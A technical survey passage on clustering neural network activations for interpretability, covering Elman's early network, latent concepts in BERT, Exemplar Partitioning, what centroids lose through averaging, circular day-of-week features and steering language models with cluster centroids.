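Researchers were clustering activations long before large language models. Elman (1990) generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word entered the network as a list of 31 numbers, with a 1 in a position unique to that word and 0s elsewhere, so the inputs contained no information about which words were alike. The network had 150 hidden neurons and received their previous activations along with each word. Elman trained it only to predict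 the next word.

After training, Elman averaged the activations for each word over all its occurrences and applied hierarchical clustering to the 29 averages. The tree had one large branch of verbs and another of nouns. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with branches further down for humans, large animals, small animals, food and breakable objects. Nobody had given the network these categories, but each of them affects which words can come next.

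Elman reported in a footnote that another researcher, Tony Plate, had pointed out a danger in averaging first. An activation in this network depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words, so their averages could be close together even if the network had learned nothing. Elman therefore also clustered the more than 27,000 individual activations. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence were mostly separate from those at the end.

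The second analysis shows that averaging had not hidden any misplaced occurrences. It may not resolve Plate's objection about the classes, since the shared contexts remained. Elman also replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Elman interpreted this as the network expecting a certain kind of word in certain contexts. That is plausible, but the result also confirms that much of a word's position comes from its context. Clustering the activations of an untrained copy of the network would have shown how much of the tree depended on learning.

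### Latent concepts in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) applied agglomerative clustering to activations from BERT, a network trained on ordinary text. They ran 250,000 news sentences through BERT and clustered about 210,000 of the word activations at each layer into 1,000 groups. Three annotators read the words from 279 of the last layer's groups in their original sentences and judged 243 of those groups (87.1%) meaningful.

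Many of the groups were finer than the categories linguists use in probing. Decimal numbers, which have a single part-of-speech tag, fell into one cluster for percentages and another for sums of money. The two clusters were neighbours in the tree, so BERT's activations grouped decimal numbers together and also divided them by use. Other clusters separated land animals from sea animals, or football players from baseball players.

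Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, meaning that at least 90% of their words had the same tag. Some of the others still followed grammatical categories, but mixed several verb forms or combined singular and plural nouns. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broad classes, the share that matched rose to 50%. Some of the remaining clusters showed associations that a researcher with a standard list of concepts would probably have missed. One contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", including uses where nothing in the sentence indicated a woman.

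The 87.1% figure is harder to interpret. The annotators agreed with one another fairly well (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they did not judge randomly assembled groups for comparison, and people are good at finding something in common among almost any set of words.

Memory was a more immediate problem, since clustering 200,000 activations this way took about 400 gigabytes. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, looked for a less demanding method that would work as well. They used versions of BERT that they had trained further to predict grammatical or semantic tags, because activations in the upper layers of such a model should group by tag. They then measured alignment, the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same tag, and coverage, the share of tags with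 at least one such cluster.

K-means with 600 clusters had an alignment of 60.2% with part-of-speech tags on the same 245,000 words, compared with 47.8% for agglomerative clustering. Coverage was 60.0% for both. K-means could also run on the full set of 906,000 words, which raised its alignment to 68.3% and its coverage to 75.5%. That took nine hours and 14 gigabytes of memory, while agglomerative clustering needed almost fourteen hours and 450 gigabytes for about a quarter of the data. Hawasly and colleagues also tried leader clustering to reduce the full data to a manageable number of averages, which they then merged into a tree. This came close to k-means and was slightly better in two layers for one complex set of grammatical tags, but it still needed over 400 gigabytes.

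These scores measure how well each algorithm recovers categories that people already have. They are a good reason to prefer k-means because it takes less compute, but they cannot show which algorithm is better at finding categories nobody has listed.

### Choices that shape the clusters

Even without predefined features, the researcher makes choices that build assumptions into the clusters before reading any of them.

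The layer is one such choice, and clusters from one layer are a poor guide to the whole network. In the lowest layers of BERT, Dalvi and colleagues found many clusters of words that shared a string of letters, but fewer in higher layers. Clusters that matched parts of speech were mostly in the middle and upper layers, and clusters of words that began a sentence appeared only near the top. A short online post, *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering*, describes a similar effect in a small transformer trained to add four-digit numbers. Its method is to pick one example and look at the examples with the closest activations. At some stages of the network, these neighbours show which digits it is adding, and at others they show how it handles the carry.

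The choice of data also matters, because a cluster can contain only the words the researcher includes. To save memory, Dalvi and colleagues left out grammatical words such as "in", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. Their clusters could not have shown different uses of "in", however clearly BERT distinguished them. When Hawasly and colleagues left out words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, the data halved and coverage of the part-of-speech tags at layer 20 of Llama-2-7B fell from 55.6% to 28.9%.

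The researcher also has to decide how to measure distance. K-means normally uses straight-line distance, which gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. If the heights in the four-point example were ten times larger, the points would be (0,0), (0,10), (4,0) and (4,10). Grouping left against right would then have an error of 100 and grouping top against bottom an error of 16, so top against bottom, previously the worse division, would become the better one. A direction with large variation is not necessarily more important to the network.

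A common alternative is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two activations and ignores their lengths. If the researcher first scales all activations to length 1, the two measures agree about which activations are close, because

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

Scaling suits the idea that features are directions, but it discards any information that the network stores in an activation's length.

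The angle between two activations depends on the point it is measured from, so the researcher must also decide whether to centre the activations by subtracting their average. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 when measured from the origin. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that language model activations were strongly concentrated around one average direction in every layer and model tested. This shared component would dominate the comparison if the activations were not centred, but centring makes the angles depend on which collection of text supplied the average.

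Finally, the researcher sets the number of clusters or a threshold that determines it. Minimizing the squared error can't determine this number, because adding clusters can always reduce the error. With the original four points, the lowest possible error is 17 for one cluster, 1 for two, 0.5 for three and 0 for four. The error drops sharply from one cluster to two and only slightly after that, which suggests that two is the natural number. Choosing the number at this bend is a standard technique called the elbow method. Dalvi and colleagues tried the elbow method and one other on BERT's activations and found neither reliable. They chose 1,000 clusters by hand because this avoided both very large clusters and many tiny ones.

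### A tree of clusters in Qwen2.5-7B

One way to avoid committing to a single number of clusters is to build them at several levels. In 2026, a researcher did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, deliberately revisiting Elman's experiment. The data were nearly 25 million activations from layer 20, drawn from 50,000 documents in a public text collection. The researcher centred the activations, scaled them to length 1, and ran k-means with 64 clusters on a random sample of a million. Five rounds of splitting every cluster in two, using k-means with *k* = 2, then produced 2,048 clusters.

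Even the 64 large clusters were often easy to describe. Some contained mainly adjectives, verbs or nouns, and others contained place names, biomedical terms or codes for drugs. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract ones, then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The verb cluster split less neatly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" appearing on both sides. The lowest level had several clusters for the word "in", including ones for "in" after a verb, in medical contexts and at the start of a sentence.

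To check these impressions, the researcher gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of twenty short passages, each with one token marked. One set contained the twenty passages closest to a single cluster's centroid, and the decoy set contained one passage from each of twenty other clusters. The model had to identify the single-cluster set. It was right in about 97% of 500 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This comparison, which the BERT study lacked, makes it very unlikely that the model was just finding patterns in random collections.

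The same judge was right only about 79% of the time when the sets came from the features of a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions. The researcher noticed that the two methods had drawn on very different numbers of examples, which gave clustering an advantage. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate passages, so the twenty shown to the judge were the top 0.01%. Each autoencoder feature had about 39, so the judge saw roughly the top half, which would include many weak examples. Even with 2,048 clusters, the twenty passages would come from around 5,000. A fair comparison would take examples from the same part of each ranking.

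The test is also easy for clusters built around a single word. The judge would immediately distinguish twenty passages in which the marked token is always "in" from twenty with different tokens marked, whether or not the cluster captured anything about how the word is used. And because the judge saw only the examples nearest the centroid, a high score does not show that the rest of the cluster is equally coherent.

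The researcher then tried changing the model's activations. While the model processed the last token of a prompt, the experiment replaced the activation at layer 20 with

h′ = m + ‖h − m‖ c

Here *m* is the average of all activations, *h* is the original activation, and *c* is the direction from *m* to a cluster's centroid, scaled to length 1. The new activation is as far from the average as the original, but in the direction of the chosen cluster's centroid.

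One prompt ended with the Java code "import java", which the model normally continued with the name of a standard Java package. When the researcher replaced the direction of the last token's activation with that of a cluster for "org" in similar lines of code, the model continued with a package whose name begins with "org". Another prompt broke off mid-sentence, after "was". When the researcher used the direction of a cluster for full stops, the model produced a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence. In both cases, the model behaved as though the last token had been a typical member of the chosen cluster.

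These interventions provide evidence that reading the clusters cannot. But two chosen examples do not show how often the method works, and the researcher did not report a comparison with other directions of the same size. Each cluster also represented a particular token, so the experiment does not show whether a cluster with a more abstract theme would have a matching effect.

### Exemplar Partitioning

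Exemplar Partitioning, the method that Rumbelow introduced in 2026, applies leader clustering to language models. It starts with a calibration sample of activations, which determines both the centre and the distance threshold. To find the centre, it scales the sampled activations to length 1, averages them, and scales the result to length 1 again, which gives an average direction *u*. The centre μ lies along *u*, at a distance equal to the average projection of the original activations onto *u*. Every activation *a* then becomes

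φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

and the distance between two activations is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their transformed versions.

The researcher sets the threshold by choosing a percentile, *p*. For each batch of the sample, the method finds the distance that *p*% of activation pairs fall below, then averages these distances to get the threshold. With *p* = 10, for example, about one pair in ten is close enough for one activation to join the other's region.

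The main pass then goes through a large body of text in batches. Activations within the threshold of an existing exemplar join the region of the nearest one. The method runs leader clustering on the remaining activations, and each leader becomes a new exemplar. The pass stops when a batch, normally 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplars. Any later activation belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar, even if it lies outside the threshold.

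Exemplars never move, unlike the centroids in k-means. Rumbelow had found that when each cluster's position was a running average, some clusters drifted towards the average of all the data and absorbed most of the incoming activations. An exemplar is also a real activation from a known piece of text, whereas an average may be a vector that the model would never produce. The method still records each region's average for later use, but does not use it to assign activations to regions.

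The number of regions depends heavily on the percentile. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, *p* = 10 produced 203 regions, *p* = 4 produced 1,193 and *p* = 1 produced 20,295. Setting the threshold at the same percentile does not guarantee the same level of detail in different settings. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of the model, *p* = 1 produced only 5,796 regions.

The threshold sets how finely the activations are grouped, as a small experiment with colours shows. Rumbelow wrote 300 prompts in the form "40 (blue) red", using different numbers and every ordered pair of two different colours from red, blue and yellow. With a coarse threshold, the activations at the final token fell into three regions, one for each final colour. A finer threshold gave six regions, one for each ordered pair. An even finer threshold gave 29 regions and split up prompts that shared the same pair. No setting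 produced a region for "blue in brackets" regardless of the final colour. The groupings into three and six regions both describe real patterns in the prompts, so neither number is the single correct one.

The number of regions also depends on more than how complex the input is. Using thresholds calibrated on general text, with *p* = 8, Rumbelow built separate dictionaries for mathematics, computer code and chat. The mathematics, code and chat dictionaries had 50, 44 and 58 regions at layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, and 54, 42 and 89 at layer 20. Only the chat dictionary grew much in the deeper layer. This may reflect how the model processes each kind of text, but the counts also depend on the threshold and the stopping rule.

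The stopping rule can miss rare kinds of activation. If a kind that needs its own region appeared independently, on average once in every 16,384 activations, a batch of that size would contain none about 37% of the time, and the method could stop without ever encountering one. Rumbelow describes the rule as a property of the observed stream and notes that new text could still produce new regions, but did not test longer stopping windows.

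### Rebuilding the regions in a different order

Leader clustering depends on the order of the data, so some regions might exist only because a particular activation came early. To measure this, Rumbelow built five dictionaries from the same text, each in a different order, with the same centre and threshold. The experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and three percentiles, which gave dictionaries averaging about 300, 1,200 and 4,900 regions.

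An algorithm paired the regions of any two dictionaries one to one so that the averages of the paired regions were as similar as possible overall. The stability of a region is the mean cosine similarity between its average and those of its partners in the other four dictionaries. A value of 1 means that the average pointed in the same direction in all five dictionaries.

Rumbelow wanted to predict this from a single dictionary, since building five would make a cheap method less cheap. The prediction uses the number of members in a region, *n*, and their coherence, *c*, which is the length of the average of their transformed activations. Coherence is 1 if all the members point in the same direction, and it falls as they spread out. The score is

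D = log₁₀(n × c²)

A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 scores log₁₀(250), or about 2.4, while one with 5 members and a coherence of 0.9 scores about 0.6. The idea is that an average of many activations that agree with one another is more likely to persist when the order changes.

The score predicted stability fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.68 at all three percentiles (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Average stability was 0.80 to 0.83 in the highest-scoring fifth of regions and 0.59 to 0.62 in the lowest-scoring fifth. Even the high-scoring regions changed, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

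Most of the predictive power comes from size. The logarithm of the number of members alone had a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with stability, and adding coherence improved the prediction only slightly. An exemplar's closeness to its region's average was not a useful sign of stability, and the correlation was weakly negative. Rumbelow's explanation is that in an evenly filled part of activation space, almost any exemplar will be near the middle of its own region, but the region's boundaries are arbitrary and will change the next time the clustering is run.

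Rumbelow suggests ranking regions by this score and setting aside the least stable before interpreting the rest or using them in interventions. This filtering would remove many regions that depend on the order of the data, but would also tend to remove small regions, including any that correspond to rare features. Rumbelow did not test whether it improves the dictionary, and used unfiltered dictionaries to detect named concepts.

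## What is lost when a cluster is summarised by its average

A cluster can have thousands of members, so researchers usually replace it with a single vector. They may name the cluster after the activations nearest its centroid, or push a model's activations towards that centroid to see the effect. Even Exemplar Partitioning, which forms its regions around real activations, stores each region's average. Averaging keeps what the members share but cancels out their differences, which researchers sometimes need.

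### The geometry of a centroid

Suppose a cluster contains *n* activations of length 1, and the cosine similarity between two different members is *r* on average. The squared length of the centroid μ is the average of all *n*² products between members. Of these, *n* are products of a vector with itself, which equal 1, and the other *n*(*n* − 1) average *r*. Therefore

‖μ‖² = r + (1 − r)/n

In a large cluster the last term is negligible, so the centroid has a length of about √r. The average squared distance from a member to the centroid is 1 − ‖μ‖², or about 1 − *r*. The average squared distance between two members is 2 − 2*r*. Taking square roots gives typical distances, shown here with the values for *r* = 0.3:

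| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the centroid | √r | 0.55 |
| Distance from a member to the centroid | √(1 − r) | 0.84 |
| Distance between two members | √(2(1 − r)) | 1.18 |

Typical members are √2 times as far from each other as they are from the centroid, whatever the value of *r*. But the centroid is only 0.55 long, much shorter than the members, which all have length 1. Stretching it to length 1 removes that mismatch and puts it about 0.95 from a typical member. Even then, it may not point in the direction of any real activation.

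A simple model shows where the missing length goes. Let each member be

h = √r s + √(1 − r) e

where *s* is a direction that all members share and *e* is a direction of the member's own, at right angles to *s* and to every other member's *e*. Any two members then have a cosine similarity of exactly *r*. In the average, the shared part stays at √r *s*, while the individual parts point in so many different directions that they nearly cancel. With *r* = 0.3, the shared part makes up 30% of each member's squared length, and the centroid omits the other 70%. This does no harm if the individual parts are noise. If they record which language a text is in, or which of four answers is correct, the centroid contains no trace of it.

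The same formula helps to interpret coherence, the length of a region's average in Exemplar Partitioning. In a large region, squaring the coherence gives the average cosine similarity between members, so a coherence of 0.5 means that two members have a similarity of only 0.25 on average. Coherence makes small regions look tighter than they are. Five activations at right angles to one another would have a coherence of 0.45, and a region with one member always has a coherence of 1.

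### Averages that match no real example

The average of a cluster of images can look unlike any image in the cluster. *The Laplacian K-Modes Algorithm for Clustering* (Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2014) gives the example of a handwritten 1 rotated to different angles. Each picture is recognisable as a 1, but their average is not, because each rotation puts the ink on different pixels. *Spatial Transformer K-Means* (Cosentino, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) reports that k-means on the pixels of handwritten characters, faces and hand gestures produced blurry centroids that could not have occurred in the data.

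To fix this, they bent each image to fit the centroid as well as possible before averaging. This made the centroids much sharper, and the share of handwritten digits assigned to the right cluster rose from 53% to 92% in the best of ten runs. Bending the images also changed which cluster they joined, so better averaging was not the only reason for the improvement. Still, the result suggests that the blur comes from averaging examples that do not line up, and that averages are less of a problem when they do.

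A network's activations might be more alike than the pixels are. If a layer responds to a 1 in nearly the same way at every angle, the activations have a high *r* and their average is close to all of them. A researcher has to measure whether this is true of a particular cluster.

Outliers can also move a centroid away from the data. If nine activations are at 1 on some axis and a tenth is at 21, their average is 3, although none of them is at 3. Scaling activations to length 1 limits this effect because no single member can then be very far from the others.

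An exemplar is always a vector that the network has produced, but Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán point out that exemplars are often noisy and may not represent their neighbours well. They prefer the mode, the point where a cluster's members are most densely packed. An algorithm finds it by repeatedly moving a point to the average of the members around it, giving the nearest ones the most weight. A setting controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If it falls very slowly, the mode is the ordinary average because all members count equally, and if it falls very fast, the mode is practically an exemplar because only the closest member counts. A mode between these extremes can cancel the noise in individual members without blending members that are far apart.

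### Activation Atlas

The best-known pictures of averaged activations are in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019). They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded the activation at one random position in each photograph. They then laid out the activations on a plane using UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep similar points together. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image that would make the network produce something like that average. On the resulting map, animal heads shade into fur, legs, ground, beaches and open water.

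The cells are not clusters in the original activation space, because UMAP compresses hundreds of dimensions into two and may put unlike activations side by side. K-means centroids are at least near activations that the network produces, but when Carter and colleagues tried k-means and two other clustering methods, they found the pictures worse and harder to interpret. Although this judgement was subjective, it shows that the clarity of a picture is a poor guide to how faithfully the average represents its members.

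Each cell also has a label for the object class that its activations support most. To choose the label, the researchers estimated how much each activation raised the score of every class, then averaged these estimates over the cell. An activation's effect can depend on the rest of the picture, so this average can hide opposite effects in different pictures. In early layers, the average effects were small and the top classes were fairly arbitrary.

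Despite these problems, the atlas led to predictions that the class names would not have suggested. One cell that supported "great white shark" looked partly like a baseball, apparently because red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and gums. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to great white shark. Ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 photographs, produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time. The averages had preserved something that affected the network's output, even if no single activation looked like them.

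### Rings with an empty middle

Some features have a shape that makes their average especially misleading. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months. In an idealised version, day *k* is at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

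for *k* from 0 to 6. The seven points are all at a distance of 1 from the origin, and their average is (0, 0), in the middle of the circle, where there is no day.

Real activations also have components outside the plane of the circle, and the centroid keeps the ones that all seven days share. It could therefore describe "a day of the week" well without containing any information about which day it is or which day comes next. Language models need that information. In Engels and colleagues' experiments, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used the circles for tasks such as working out which day comes a certain number of days after another.

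Engels and colleagues set out two conditions, either of which would justify replacing the circle of days with two ordinary features, one for each axis, after rotating and shifting the axes if necessary. The two coordinates could be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude could be for place names, or the feature could be a mixture of parts that never occur together, as with different breeds of dog. The circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are not independent, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, and most days have a substantial amount of both. Real data only approximately meet or fail these conditions, so the researchers measured how far each candidate feature departed from them.

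Engels and colleagues reported that the time of day shifts the activations slightly towards the neighbouring day, so Monday evening might lie between Monday and Tuesday on the circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the circle is continuous in this way and found seven separate states. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged the activations for each day over a set of sentences and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved an activation in layer 2 around the curve in equal steps. The model's output changed little while the activation was near a day's average and quickly while it was between days.

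They also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change in layer 2 alters the activation in layer 28. Earlier work had found that models tend to be less sensitive around activations that occur naturally. Sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. This may be because the language has seven separate words for days, so the output has to jump from one to another. Removing those words from the output weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

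The spaces between the days were also nearly empty. The researchers gave the model sentences that combined each day with 22 different times, and 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, the time moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and adding "very rainy" instead of a time moved it about as far. Pushing an activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. In nearly 50,000 passages of ordinary text ending in the name of a day, the activations gathered around the seven positions and left the arcs between them empty.

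Gupta and colleagues found that uncertainty mostly moved activations along the spokes rather than from one day towards the next. Averaging could have hidden this. Given a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", a model might produce an activation near Monday in some versions of the sentence and near Tuesday in others. The average would be halfway between the two days, and a researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the model represents uncertainty as an intermediate position. When the activations formed more than one group, Gupta and colleagues therefore examined each group separately.

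Some shapes do have points in the middle, however. Small transformers trained on sequences from a process with hidden states can represent their uncertainty about the current state as a position in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and a point inside for a mixture of probabilities. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B and selected 13 candidates. In four of them, the position of an interior point predicted next-token probabilities better than any single direction from the sparse autoencoder. None of three control groups passed that test. Levinson considers this preliminary evidence that some interior points are real mixtures.

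Even then, the centroid could be misleading. If a third of a cluster's members are at each corner of the triangle, their average is its centre, which represents equal probabilities of the three states. The network can produce such an activation, but it would represent uncertainty about the state, whereas every member of the cluster represents certainty.

### Differences in spread and rare members

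Two groups can have the same centroid and very different members. If one group consists of (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and another of (0, −5) and (0, 5), both average to (0, 0), although they vary in different directions and by different amounts. K-means would not return two such clusters, because it separates clusters by their centroids. They can arise when a researcher compares groups formed in some other way, such as the activations for one topic before and after further training. The activations may have spread out or begun to vary along a new direction even if the centroid has not moved.

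Ignoring spread can also put activations in the wrong cluster. Suppose two clusters contain the same number of activations. Along one axis, the narrow cluster is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wide cluster is centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 5. The nearest-centroid rule places the boundary at 5, so it assigns an activation at 4 to the narrow cluster, even though that activation is four standard deviations from the narrow cluster's centre and only 1.2 from the wide cluster's. If both clusters are normally distributed, that activation is about 290 times more likely to come from the wide cluster, and the rule assigns 16% of the wide cluster's activations to the narrow one.

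An average can hide rare members. If 990 members of a cluster vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and ten members of a distinct subgroup are at 5, the centroid is at about 0.05. Chance alone would move the average of 1,000 such activations by about 0.03, so the shift is barely noticeable. Reading the passages nearest the centroid will not reveal the subgroup either, since its members are among the farthest away. Carter and colleagues had a similar problem with their grid, where cells of the wrong size sometimes hid important features in the averages. They addressed it by making the cells smaller as the viewer zooms in.

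### Averages that move while the clusters form

Averages cause a different problem when an algorithm updates them as new activations arrive. The simple model from earlier in this section suggests why running averages let some regions absorb most of the data in Rumbelow's early attempts. If a new activation has a cosine similarity of *r* to each of a region's *n* members, its similarity to their average is

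r / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With *r* = 0.3, the similarity between a new activation and the region's average is 0.30 when the region has one member, 0.49 when it has ten and 0.54 when it has a hundred. The similarity rises because the region has grown, even though the new activation is no more like the individual members. A region that gains members early therefore accepts activations that it would have rejected when it was smaller, and each addition can move its average closer to the average of all the data. Fixed exemplars avoid this because the similarity between two real activations does not depend on how many others have joined the region.

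K-means also moves its centroids, but unlike an algorithm that processes each activation only once, it can correct its earlier assignments in the next round.

### Why centroids make good detectors

Once the regions are fixed, the same property becomes an advantage. In the simple model, a new member of the cluster has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to any one exemplar and 0.55 to the direction of the centroid. An unrelated activation should be equally similar to both. The centroid therefore separates members from non-members better than an exemplar does, because averaging removes the peculiarities of individual activations. Difference in means uses the same effect.

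Rumbelow measured the benefit with AxBench, a benchmark of 500 named concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools". Each concept comes with 144 short training texts, half of which contain it. For each text, every region received a score equal to the highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and the vector representing the region. The region with the best AUROC on the training texts became the detector for that concept, and 72 new texts tested it. The experiment used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, and Rumbelow ran it with averages and with exemplars at five levels of detail:

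| Regions | AUROC with averages | AUROC with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

Averages performed better than exemplars in all five dictionaries. The gap was largest in the dictionary with 5,796 regions, where averages did best and exemplars did worst. It was 0.105 there, about twice the mean gap. The gap almost disappeared in the largest dictionary, perhaps because one of its 18,674 exemplars often happens to suit the concept.

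A vector can work as a detector even if its length is unrealistic or the network never produces it, because a detector only has to score texts with the concept higher than texts without it. The averages did less well at representing the members of a cluster. In another test, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 203 regions, Rumbelow rebuilt each activation from its region's direction and the activation's strength along that direction. Averages accounted for 53% of the variation and exemplars for 50%.

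Averages did better elsewhere, but exemplars had a slight advantage in probing. Rumbelow trained probes to predict properties of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, from the share of its tokens in each of the 203 regions. Assigning each token to the region with the nearest exemplar gave 78.6% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the nearest average. Probes using the full activations were 95.9% accurate.

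### Giving each region its own directions

Instead of choosing between an average and an exemplar, a researcher can keep the average and add a description of how the members vary around it. This is what Shafran and colleagues do with a mixture of factor analysers, the statistical model behind their regions. It treats each activation in region *k* as

h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

μₖ is the region's centroid, and the columns of Wₖ are a few directions, ten in the main experiments. *z* is the vector of the activation's displacements along these directions, and ε is noise that affects each coordinate independently. The centroid and directions differ between regions, but the noise has the same size in all of them.

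Training starts from k-means centroids. It then adjusts the centroids, the directions, the noise and the relative sizes of the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. To assign an activation, the method asks how probable it would be under each region, taking account of the region's size and spread:

p(k | h) = πₖ N(h; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(h; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

In this formula, πₖ is the share of activations in region *k*, N is the bell-shaped Gaussian density, and Cₖ describes the spread produced by the region's directions and the noise. For regions like the tight and wide clusters above, the method would assign the activation at 4 to the wide cluster.

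The directions recover some of the differences that averaging removes. One region in Llama-3.1-8B contains uses of the word "National". Moving an activation to the region's centroid makes words such as "Museum", "Institute" and "Championship" more likely to come next. One of the region's ten directions favours "League" and "Hockey", and another favours "Committee" and "Congress". These are selected examples, and only the space that the ten directions span is meaningful, because rotating them within it gives an equally good description of the data.

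Adding directions also made the descriptions more accurate. Replacing each activation with its nearest k-means centroid gave a squared error 1.3 to 1.5 times that of a mixture with the same number of regions. Sparse autoencoders had lower errors than the largest mixtures at two of the four layers tested and higher errors at the other two.

Shafran and colleagues also estimated how much of each reconstruction was interpretable, weighting each part by its size. The share was 96% for mixtures and 29% for sparse autoencoders, but the standards were different. For the movement within a region, graduate students judged whether the nearest activations had something in common that the farthest ones lacked. For the autoencoders, a language model judged whether existing descriptions of the directions fitted the text. Some of the gap may therefore come from poor descriptions rather than meaningless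 directions.

### What the centroids keep and what they lose

The most informative test used a benchmark that measures how well a method locates a particular variable in a model's activations. The method must select the parts of an activation that carry the variable, and the researchers then intervene on those parts and check whether the model's output changes as it should. Three of the variables are a place's continent, country and language, and the fourth is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice list.

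Shafran and colleagues fitted new, smaller mixtures to the benchmark's own training data, without labels, and then used labels to select the relevant centroids and directions. They compared the results with published scores for two supervised methods. Desiderata-Based Masking (DBM) learns which coordinates of the activation to select, and Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns the best directions for the task. The scores are percentages:

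| Model | Variable | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
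| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat DBM on five of the eight tasks and DAS on the two continent tasks, by small margins. DAS beat the mixtures on answer position by 12 points for Gemma and 21 for Llama. The mixtures' scores come from the best of several settings, so they are slightly inflated.

Repeating the test on Gemma-2-2B with the centroids alone hardly changed the scores for the three facts about places, which were 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. The score on the multiple-choice task fell from 80% to 39%. The centroids omit the differences between members of the same region, which contained most of what the method needed to change the answer position.

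Shafran and colleagues conclude that facts about places are encoded mainly by which region an activation is in. But in another experiment they fitted a single factor analyser to all the data, with one centroid and one set of directions, and it matched the full mixture on those three tasks, so centroids are sufficient for these tasks but not necessary. On the multiple-choice task the single factor analyser reached only 35%, so there the method needed both the regions and the directions within them.

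Centroids did well in steering, where a researcher tries to make a model write about a chosen concept by changing its activations. Shafran and colleagues started from the words "I think that" and moved the activation part of the way to a centroid:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

A language model rated how fluent the resulting text was and how well it matched the centroid's description. Centroids had a higher combined score than sparse autoencoder directions and difference in means, a supervised method, at most of the layers tested, with an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B as the exception. Their median score was about twice as high on Gemma-2-2B and a third higher on Llama-3.1-8B. Two other supervised approaches did better than the centroids: ReFT-r1, which trains a direction for each concept, and telling the model in the prompt what to write about.

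The methods steered towards different concepts. Each centroid had to produce text that matched a description of its own region, while difference in means had to produce concepts taken from the autoencoder's descriptions. Part of the centroids' advantage could therefore come from easier targets. Their text was also a little less fluent. In the later layer of Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.85 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.00 for both the autoencoder and difference in means.

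Steering also worked better when the researchers treated the centroid as a location and moved the activation towards it. When they instead added the centroid to the activation as if it were a direction, the average score in a separate test fell from 0.24 to 0.12.

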